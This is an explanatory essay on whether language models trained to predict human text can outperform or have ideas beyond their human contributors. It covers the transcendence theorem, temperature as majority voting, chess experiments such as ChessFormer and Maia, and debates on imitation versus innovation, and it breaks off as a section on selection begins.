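# Can a model trained to predict human text have ideas that no human contributor had?

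## What it means to go beyond every contributor

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one piece at a time. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and change those numbers until the network predicts existing text well. The text comes from books, websites, scientific papers and computer code. People wrote nearly all of it, and those people are the model's contributors.

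In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use models trained on human chess games to dispute the natural assumption that a program built to imitate people can at best equal them. Their argument is hard to follow without definitions, because "better than people" and "a new idea" each have several meanings.

### Next-token prediction and the mixture

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the network so that the real token would have received a little more probability. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Added up over a text, the penalties make the cross-entropy loss, which Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When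 You're Wrong*, write as

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the context, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, *y<sub>&lt;t</sub>* stands for the tokens before it, and π is the probability the model assigns. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 100%, 0.69 if the probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. A model with only this training is called a base model.

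The term "next-token prediction" describes how developers train a model but little of what happens inside it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training with evolution: natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. The essay's AI example is Anthropic's model Claude. To predict where a line of text will break, Claude uses a method nobody designed: it represents its position in the line on spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to make comparisons. The training objective does not specify how the model works inside, but it does determine which output gives the lowest loss, and a small calculation shows what that output is.

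Suppose contributors have completed the same sentence many times, half of them with the number 2 and half with 10. A model gets the lowest possible average loss, 0.69, by giving each number a probability of one half. If it gives 2 a probability of 0.9 and 10 a probability of 0.1, the average loss rises to 1.20, because the loss rises more on each 10 than it falls on each 2. If it puts 99% on 6, the average of the two, and splits the rest between 2 and 10, the average loss is 5.3.

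Xie and colleagues give the general rule that average cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a perfect learner reproduces the frequencies in the data.

Those frequencies come from many people. Zhang and colleagues assume that all contributors write equally often in every context, and so they take the plain average of the contributors' distributions. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, use a more realistic form, in which the weights depend on the context:

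$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

The term *f<sub>i</sub>*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that contributor *i* would write *y* after the context *x*, and *g*(*i* | *x*) is the probability that contributor *i* is writing, given that context. The mixture is the sum of *f<sub>i</sub>*(*y* | *x*) over all contributors, weighted by *g*(*i* | *x*). If half of all contributors say 2, but nine in ten of those who write in a technical style say 10, then nine in ten of the mixture's answers to a question in technical language will be 10.

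The mixture averages the contributors' probabilities, not their answers. A perfect learner completes the sentence above with 2 half the time and with 10 half the time, and never with 6. A program trained to minimize squared error on a single number would output 6. *Mixture density networks* (Bishop, 1994) points out that the average of several correct values need not be correct, and proposes networks that model the whole distribution instead. In a longer answer, each token the model outputs joins the context and changes the contributors' weights in the mixture. Once the model has written 2, the contributors who say 2 count for more, so the explanation that follows will tend to be theirs.

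*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Kalai's birthday on three separate occasions, answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong (the birthday is in autumn). They look like separate draws from a spread of plausible dates, as one would expect from a system that samples rather than averages.

The perfect learner is an idealization. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the distribution of text exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. For the question of new ideas, it matters more that the loss determines the best output only for contexts that occur in the training text. After a context in which no contributor ever wrote, the mixture formula has no contributors' predictions to average, so the output depends on how the network generalizes.

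### Temperature

A list of probabilities is not yet a text. Software has to pick a token at each step, and developers can adjust that choice with a setting, the temperature. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the standard formula. With τ for the temperature, it is

$$p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Suppose the model gives 10 a probability of 0.6 and 2 a probability of 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 turns these into 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 0.1 into 0.98 and 0.02. Near 0, the model practically always outputs its most probable token. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. No temperature changes the order of the candidates or gives a chance to one whose probability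 was zero, so temperature alone will not produce a 6 either.

If training works as described, human writing should have the same statistics as text sampled from the model at a temperature of 1. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, checked this by finding the temperature at which a base model would have been most likely to produce each text. With the open model Qwen3 14B Base and 300 texts from each of nine collections, the average temperatures ranged from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news, so the base model's probabilities come close to the spread of what people write.

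Temperature acts on one token at a time, so a low temperature does not always produce the most probable complete answer, as Karan and Du prove. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.6 and leads to either of two endings with equal chance, while another has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one ending. At a temperature near 0, the model chooses the first opening and produces a sentence with a probability of 0.3, although a sentence with a probability of 0.4 was available. Describing low-temperature output as "the model's most probable answer" is therefore exact for one-token answers but approximate for longer ones.

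### Four standards for beating people

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "superhuman". Each compares the model's average squared error over some set of questions with a different measure of human error. Suppose two people answer two questions, and the right answer to both is 10. The first person answers 11 and 16, and the second answers 6 and 8. In the formulas below, *a* is the right answer, *â<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s answer, *n* is the number of people, and *E* is the average over questions.

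| Standard | The model's error is no greater than | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individual people's errors | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 14.25 |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ | 3.125 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 10 |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each separate question | $E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 2.5 |

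A model with an error of 5 would comfortably beat the better of these two people but lose to their averaged answer. The medium and strong standards have no fixed order, as Cunningham notes. If the second person had answered 10 both times, the best single person would have had an error of 0 and the averaged answer an error of about 4.6, so the strong standard would have been harder.

At a temperature of 1 and with equal weights, a perfect learner of the mixture gives the first person's answer half the time and the second person's the other half. Its expected error in the table is 14.25, the same as the average person's. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result that a learner cannot do better than its best contributor under those conditions.

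Their term for doing better is transcendence: a model scores higher on average than the best single contributor to its training data. Formally,

$$R(\hat f) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

where *f̂* is the trained model, *f<sub>i</sub>* is contributor *i*, and *R* is the average reward. To compute *R*, draw questions from a test set, draw an answer to each, and score every answer with a reward function, which might give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward is the squared error with a minus sign in front, transcendence is Cunningham's strong standard, except that a tie meets the strong standard and does not count as transcendence.

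A model can achieve transcendence without giving a single new answer. Abreu and colleagues mention a chatbot that converses equally well about cryptography, international law and the novels of Dostoevsky. Perhaps no contributor has that range, but for each question put to the chatbot, some contributor may have been able to answer just as well or better. To have an insight that nobody had, the model must outdo every contributor on the question that the insight answers, which is the super-strong standard applied to a single question. Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily meet the other three standards, by reducing noise and combining expertise. For the super-strong standard, Cunningham lists three possible routes: interpolating between what different people know, starting from better assumptions than theirs, or drawing on knowledge that people use but can't state.

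That list leaves out one simple method, averaging, which is sometimes enough when the answers are numbers. If one person says 7 and another says 13, their average of 10 can be closer to the truth than either answer, but few would call it an insight. An insight nobody had must therefore meet the fourth standard, but meeting that standard is not enough. On some questions, no model can surpass people. Cunningham observes that an ordinary sentence means whatever readers take it to mean, so human performance is by definition the upper limit.

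### New sentences, new combinations and new ideas

All four standards measure accuracy, which is separate from novelty. The false birthdays may well be statements that no one had ever written, but they are worthless. A correct date from an encyclopedia is accurate but not new. The standards do not apply to a poem or a research proposal, because neither has a right answer to compare it with.

For novelty the usual starting point is the work of the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. A creative idea, for Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, is new, surprising and valuable, and the last two conditions exclude the merely new. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes three ways in which such ideas come about:

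- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump is an example.
- Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, whose rules allow far more than anyone has yet produced. Most new sonnets and most new molecules of a known type belong here.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules. On the assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one, and so opened up the whole field of aromatic chemistry.

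Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, since even a slight change to a rule allows something that was impossible before. So someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

Ideas also differ in who has had them before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a torn sleeve. The thought is new to her, though Shakespeare had it four centuries earlier. Boden calls such an idea psychologically creative, and calls an idea historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, no one has had it before. Saying that a model had an idea none of its contributors had is a slightly weaker claim than saying the idea is historically creative, because an idea can be missing from the training text and still be familiar to people who never wrote it down or whose writing the developers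 did not collect.

The two distinctions are independent. Harvey's idea of the heart as a pump combined familiar things and was new to everyone at the time. So the complaint that a language model "only recombines" what people wrote, even where it is true, does not settle whether the model can have an idea that none of them had.

New sentences are easy to produce. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program can generate endless grammatical sentences about cats chasing rats, some of them never written before, by choosing each word to fit the ones just before it. A pun such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" is harder, because the writer has to find a word linked to both spies and shoes before writing the question. Nagarajan and colleagues designed artificial tasks to test Boden's combinational and exploratory kinds of creativity,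 but not the transformational kind. They credited an output only if it was coherent, absent from the training data and different from the model's other outputs. They used artificial tasks partly because it is hard to establish that anything a model writes is original when it has trained on the whole internet.

In 2009 Boden judged combinational creativity the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. Programs could combine ideas endlessly, but they lacked the knowledge of the world that people use to tell an apt combination from a pointless one. Training on a large part of what people have written gives a language model much of that knowledge. This doesn't guarantee that the model can pick out the few combinations worth keeping, and the evidence that it can is more mixed.

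### Prediction and the systems people use

The mixture describes a base model, which few people use. Xie and colleagues note that nearly all modern language models go through reinforcement learning as their last stage of training. The model generates outputs, some procedure scores them, and training raises the probability of whatever scored well, however rare it was in human writing. The model is now trained to maximize reward, so the frequencies in the data no longer determine the best output. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison for OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers agreed well with how often those answers were right, but afterwards the agreement was worse.

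Researchers are still studying how much this stage adds. Zhang and colleagues set it aside and assume that prediction has already supplied the relevant knowledge and skill. Karan and Du describe a large literature on whether reinforcement learning creates abilities that the base model lacked, or mostly makes the model more likely to show what it could already do. Whether prediction is enough to go beyond every contributor is therefore a separate question from whether these systems can do so, and the two questions need different evidence. An experiment on a base model, with no reward and no search, bears on whether prediction is enough. A mathematical discovery by a commercial system in 2026 can show that these systems go beyond every contributor, but it doesn't settle the question about prediction unless someone shows that a base model could have found the same result.

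## The view that imitation can only average

The case against prediction begins with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues that perfect imitation alone never achieves transcendence. The proof is short.

Take one question, *x*. Each possible answer *y* earns a reward *r*(*x*, *y*). A contributor's expected reward on the question is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by the probability that the contributor gives that answer. With equal weights, the mixture is the plain average of the *k* contributors' distributions, so a perfect learner's expected reward is

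$$r_x(\hat f) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_x(f_i)$$

which is the average of the contributors' expected rewards. Averaging over all the test questions gives

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it.

Suppose three contributors answer 50%, 60% and 70% of questions correctly. A model that imitates each of them a third of the time gets 60% right, ten points less than the best of the three. Adding a fourth contributor who is right 20% of the time would lower the model's score to 50%. A bigger network would not help, since the theorem already assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. The model matches its best contributor only if all the contributors are equally good.

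### What the proof depends on

The proof applies only when the temperature is 1, all contributors have equal weight, and the training text covers every test question. At a temperature near 0, the model's score is no longer an average of the contributors' scores, and it can be higher than all of them if the contributors make different mistakes.

Equal weights matter less than one might expect. If some contributors write more than others, but in the same proportion on every subject, the model's score is a weighted average of theirs, and a weighted average cannot exceed the best score either. The ceiling gives way only if the weights shift from question to question towards the people who know the answer, as when chemists write most of the chemistry. Even then, the model's expected reward on any single question obeys

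$$r_x(\hat f) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i \mid x)\, r_x(f_i) \le \max_i r_x(f_i)$$

where *g*(*i* | *x*) is again contributor *i*'s weight in the mixture. So the model may beat every contributor over a whole examination, but at a temperature of 1 there is no question on which it beats the person who is best at that question. For an insight that nobody had, the single question is what counts.

A low temperature can raise the model's score on a single question above the best contributor's, but only by making the model more likely to give an answer that some contributor might have given. An answer that no contributor would ever give still has a probability of zero. Likewise, if each training text has one author, a perfect learner gives a long answer a positive probability only if one person might have written all of it.

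The theorem assumes that the training text covers every question, and real text comes nowhere near doing so. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on a database of about a billion chess games, and after about the sixteenth move most of the positions before the endgame occur only once. A new game therefore soon reaches a position that no contributor ever faced, and the theorem does not limit how good or bad the model's move there can be. Zhang and colleagues write that extending their analysis to reasoning, or to the combination of skills, means giving up the assumption of full coverage. The theorem rules out new insights on questions that people have answered many times, but it does not apply to contexts in which nobody has written.

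### Imitation and innovation

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues argue that imitation fails in unfamiliar contexts. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes language models as a cultural technology that, like writing, print and libraries, gives people access to what others already know. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu compares language models to a new kind of library or search engine.

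On this account, culture advances through a balance of imitation and innovation. Imitation passes knowledge on, whether or not it is true. For example, children will copy every step of a demonstrated action, even steps that plainly do nothing. Innovation produces new knowledge, which requires testing ideas against the world. A person forms an idea of what causes what, acts on it, sees what happens and revises the idea. Next-token prediction involves no such test, because training compares the model's output only with text, not with the things the text describes.

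Yiu and colleagues allow that imitation can yield something new. The editors of a Wikipedia article produce a text that none of them could have written alone, and anyone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. They count both as interpolation, meaning generalization within what is already known, and reserve the term "innovation" for extrapolation beyond it.

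They tested the difference with everyday objects. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People associate the ruler with the compass, but only the teapot works, because one can trace around its round bottom. In the imitation part of the study, the question was which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. Forty-two children aged 3 to 7 and 30 adults took part. Five language models answered the same problems as text, at a temperature of 0, with the three objects in all six possible orders.

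| | Imitation: chose the associated object | Innovation: chose the useful object |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing on the innovation task would be right a third of the time. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did far worse because it kept picking the associated object, as one would expect of a program that has learned which words go together and little else. That description fits GPT-4 poorly. GPT-4 scored nine points below the children, but the standard errors were about four points for GPT-4 and three for the children, so chance could account for the gap. It scored 20 points below the adults, which is too large a gap for chance to explain. As Yiu and colleagues point out, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5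 had also gone through reinforcement learning from human ratings, so their scores do not measure what prediction alone can do.

The task also requires only an easy form of innovation. The teapot is already on the list, and plenty of people have traced around a pot, so the idea is at most psychologically creative in Boden's sense. Children do much worse when they have to work out a solution with tools. Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck (2024), in *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, gave children aged 4 to 9 a puzzle that required two tools, either in turn or at the same time. Both versions were hard at every age. Earlier studies had also found that children develop this ability late. School-age children readily learn such solutions from a demonstration, so by this measure they too are better at imitating than at innovating.

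Finding new uses for objects remains hard for more recent models. For *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) built about 14,000 similar household problems, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the intended object 52% of the time, but chose both the object and the intended part of it only 18% of the time. The best of the ten models, Qwen3-32B, got both right 26% of the time. Models did better when the unusual use was a relatively common one, which fits the imitation account. But GPT-5.2 also generated the problems and the official answers, so its failure to match its own answers may partly reflect flaws in the answer key. The main results also don't compare the models with people.

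Newer models have largely caught up on the other half of the 2023 work, which used a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. The machine may need one blicket or a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by experimenting. Yiu and colleagues then described the children's observations in words to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, which failed to infer the rule.

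In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, let adults and models choose their own tests on a similar machine with four objects. There were 16 possible sets of active objects and two possible rules, so there were 32 possible explanations. A test with two outcomes can at best halve the list on average, so a perfect experimenter would need about five tests. When any one active object was enough, GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in all 24 runs, and 48 of 51 adults did so. When all the active objects had to be present, GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 runs, and 34 of 51 adults succeeded. Under this harder rule, successful runs took GPT-5 about ten tests and adults about eleven. Weaker models did much worse, and DeepSeek's chat model solved one of the 24 harder cases.

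So a system that learned mostly from text can decide what evidence to collect and draw the right conclusion from it. However, GPT-5 is not a base model, and it had contact with a simulated world. Gopnik argues that innovation requires contact with a world. People needed that contact too. Under the harder rule, 69% of adults in the study who saw the results of their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 12% of those who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's.

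*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that language-model agents share a bias with human adults, who tend to assume that a single object is enough to cause an effect, while young children explore with fewer assumptions. If the models picked up that bias from what adults write, imitation hindered discovery in this case. Samiei and colleagues tested no children, although the original contrast was with children.

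### Discovery against the evidence

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that, even with contact with the world, people need a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence, or even against it, to choose which experiment to run. They call this mismatch between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry. The belief leads people to form a causal theory, which they use to choose an experiment that produces new data. Felin and Holweg argue that a language model has no such belief to start from, treats as true whatever its training text repeats most often, and cannot get beyond that text except by random fluke.

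Proponents of this view point to how children learn to speak. A child hears roughly 36.5 million words in its first five years but produces sentences unlike any it has heard. The largest models of early 2024 trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens. The comparison is good evidence that people learn from far less language than models do, but it isn't evidence that a system trained on more text can't go beyond that text.

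Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that human flight was impossible, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb took the same view in 1901. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in 1896 while attempting to fly. After Samuel Langley's machine failed in public in 1903, *The New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew later that year. They had divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, built a wind tunnel to test wings of different shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high.

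The example shows a difference between the Wrights and LeConte, who were all human. If failing to foresee flight proves that a system only imitates, then most educated people of 1900 only imitated. Felin and Holweg concede that they picked the case opportunistically, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. People and models share this difficulty, yet Felin and Holweg hold it against models. They imagine a model trained on everything written up to 1633, and object that it could not tell Galileo's astronomy, which was right, from Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was wrong.

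The Wrights' belief in flight probably did not go against the evidence, either. They asked the Smithsonian Institution for records of earlier attempts and studied the aircraft of George Cayley, Alphonse Pénaud and Octave Chanute. Machines that nobody could steer would probably crash whether or not flight was possible, so the crashes were weak evidence that it was impossible. LeConte's evidence was also weak, because it came from birds, which have no engines. A careful reader of the same records could have shared the Wrights' belief without any asymmetry between belief and data. But the Wrights could also test their ideas in a wind tunnel, which a program that only predicts text cannot do. On this reading, the example supports Gopnik's point about contact with the world more than the idea that humans have a special gift for contrary belief.

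Einstein's work on gravity is harder to explain as prediction. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses the argument that Newtonian physics faced no decisive empirical crisis when Einstein began work. If so, no amount of fitting or compressing the data would have led to the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. On this view, some discoveries change the set of explanations people consider, which is close to Boden's transformational creativity. This may well be right about how Einstein worked, but it does not follow that a network trained on the physics of the time could never have written the idea down, because the training objective does not determine what the network does in unfamiliar contexts.

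An experiment could settle more here than argument can, but the 1633 thought experiment is poorly designed to test originality. Copernicus published the heliocentric theory in 1543, so the training text could include it. At a temperature of 1, a perfect learner would usually defend the older astronomy and occasionally the Copernican one, repeating somebody in either case. The training text would have to end before the idea first appears.

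*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes several models of this kind, which developers trained from scratch on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) and trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. The training text for another model, GPT-1900, stops at 1900, before the Wrights' flight and the equivalence principle. Asking a modern model to pretend that the year is 1900 is no substitute, because it does not reliably remove later knowledge. Even a historical collection can contain later material by accident. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with questions about 2,344 historical events, since correct answers about events after the cutoff date suggest that the training text included later material.

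If such a model arrived at a later discovery, and no later text had leaked into its training data, that would be strong evidence against the averaging view. A failure would be weaker evidence for the view, because Talkie's training text is about a fiftieth of the size that Felin and Holweg give for the training text of early 2024 models.

### Where the ceiling holds

The limit Cunningham describes for sentence meaning also applies to other questions about human usage, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or which object goes best with a compass. A model can predict usage more accurately than any one speaker, since each speaker has met only part of the language, but it cannot correct every speaker about the meaning of "teapot". In the imitation half of the tool experiment, adults gave the expected answer 85% of the time. A model that scored 100% would have matched the researchers' view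 of which objects go together, without having any insight that people lacked.

The ceiling is more limiting where contributors have answered a question many times and all made the same mistake. A perfect learner then repeats the mistake at any temperature. Similarly, people mostly write about an unsolved problem that nobody has solved it, and a model that predicts such text well will produce more of the same. To get anything else from the model, someone has to give it a context in which no contributor has written.

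## The view that models gain by pooling what contributors know

Perfect imitation at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best of several equally weighted contributors. But the mixture that a model learns contains more information than any one contributor has. It includes how often each answer occurs, and when many people answer the same question, the most common answer is often better than a typical one. The context also gives clues about who is likely to know the answer. On the pooling view, models beat individual people by using this information. They can gain accuracy by denoising, in which contributors' independent errors cancel out, or by selection, in which each answer follows the people who know the subject.

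### The jury theorem

Denoising rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. A jury chooses between two verdicts by majority vote. Each juror is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and whether one juror is right has no bearing on whether another is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a larger jury is then more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. For an odd number *n* of jurors it is

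$$P_n = \sum_{m=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{n-m}$$

where each term is the probability that exactly *m* jurors are right. Take three jurors who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 65% of the time. With 101 such jurors, the majority is right 98% of the time.

Most questions have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to votes in which the most popular of several options wins, even without a majority. Voters no longer have to be right more than half the time. They only have to choose the right option more often than they choose any single wrong one. List and Goodin calculated how often the right option wins outright:

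| Chance that a voter picks each option (right option first) | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 75% | 93% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 51%, 49% | 53% | 56% | 58% | 64% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 51% | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| 35%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 51% | 88% | 97% | almost 100% |

In the last row, each voter is wrong almost two times in three, but the group of 101 is wrong only 3% of the time. The benefit of adding voters depends on the right option's lead over its nearest rival, which is why it is so small when each voter is right 51% of the time. The theorem also shows that pooling can reduce accuracy. If each of 101 jurors is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 2% of the time.

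### Low temperature as a vote

A language model holds no ballot, but a low temperature has the same effect. Suppose that players who reach a certain chess position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of three blunders 20% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a perfect learner also plays the best move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the best move's share becomes

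$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.28} \approx 57\%$$

At a temperature of 0.1 the share is 99.7%, and near 0 the model always plays the best move. It then chooses the move most players would have voted for. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner on a stage who always plays the move that an auditorium of weak players shouts loudest.

A perfect learner learns the shares exactly, as if the electorate were infinitely large. A real model has to estimate them from the examples in its training text. The table suggests that these estimates are much less reliable for a question people have answered eleven times than for one they have answered 300 times.

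Zhang and colleagues prove that a model achieves transcendence, meaning it outscores its best contributor, at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if its most probable answers score higher on average than that contributor's. This can happen even with only one contributor. Suppose someone picks at random from ten options 30% of the time and otherwise gives the right answer. That person is right 73% of the time, including lucky guesses, but a model that perfectly learns the distribution of their answers is always right at a temperature near 0.

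The model's most likely answer need not be any contributor's favourite. Suppose two players each choose the best move 40% of the time and a bad move 60% of the time, but each prefers a different bad move. In an equal mixture of the two, the best move has a probability of 40% and each bad move 30%. At a low temperature, the model consistently plays the best move, which neither player usually chooses, although both already chose it 40% of the time.

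### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with ChessFormer, a set of models with 50 million parameters each. They trained the models on games played on the chess site Lichess from January to October 2023. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a set limit, which was 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The average player on Lichess is rated about 1500.

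The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. They received no board, no rules and no player ratings, and nothing prevented them from writing an illegal move. To measure their strength, the researchers had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of the program Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

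At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although Zhang and colleagues also give about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points higher can expect about 93% of the points in a match, so ChessFormer 1000 was far better than anyone it had learned from. As the theorem predicts, these two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

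To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers analysed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played against the weakest level of Stockfish. For each move the model made at a temperature of 0.001, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and compared Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning. The lower temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. Most positions gained little, but a few gained more than five percentage points. In one of these, only one rook move saves Black from heavy losses, and the model settles on it as the temperature falls. This fits the way weak players lose. They may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment, but they don't all blunder at the same one.

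Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the games with higher rating caps. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. Stronger players' remaining errors come from what they fail to understand, and a vote can't remove those errors.

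The explanation is plausible, but three models are weak evidence for it. All three ended up near 1500, which would also happen if 1500 were the limit for a network of this size that plays without being given the board position. Training larger networks on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations. The diversity measurements also cover only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle game.

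The voting account also has trouble with the middle game, where most positions have had only one vote. The model must be pooling the moves that people made in positions its network represents as similar. Zhang and colleagues found that these internal representations reflect which side is winning. So in chess, denoising already depends on some generalization to new positions.

The result does not depend on one design. Maia, an earlier family of nine chess models, learned from about 100 million Lichess games. Its weakest version, which inspired Zhang and colleagues, trained on games by players rated between 1100 and 1200 but consistently plays at about 1500. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues liken this version to a committee of 1100-rated players who average out their individual mistakes.

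Evidence from language is weaker. Zhang and colleagues asked several language models, ranging from 163 million to 7 billion parameters, questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This result agrees with the theory, but they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the experiment does not demonstrate transcendence.

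### Contributors who are usually wrong

To test denoising on facts, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts, such as who governs which country. Simulated contributors wrote short paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs. Because the world is fictional, GPT-2 could not have learned any of these facts beforehand.

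Each contributor knew a fixed share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. To create each false belief, the researchers replaced the correct name with a random name of the same type, chosen separately for each contributor. With 100 contributors who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1.

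The vote works here because, on a typical fact, about 20 contributors agree on the right name and the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones. The number of contributors matters more than how much each one writes, because someone who believes a falsehood repeats it in every paragraph, and more text from that person doesn't cancel the error. The single contributor in the earlier example, by contrast, made a new random guess each time. With ten contributors who are each right 20% of the time, two or more would agree on the right name for only about 62% of the facts.

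Models may favour correct answers even when their training text contains just as many wrong ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes training text in which every problem occurs exactly twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would favour the correct answer 50% of the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters favoured it 59% of the time, while models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. A likely reason is that correct answers follow a common rule, which a network can store in less space than a list of unrelated mistakes. If so, training does slightly more than match frequencies. The advantage should disappear when the errors also follow a consistent rule, and the paper names such errors as a case where it may fail.

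### Selection

A vote counts everyone equally. Selection gives more weight to those who know the subject, and it works even at a temperature of 1.

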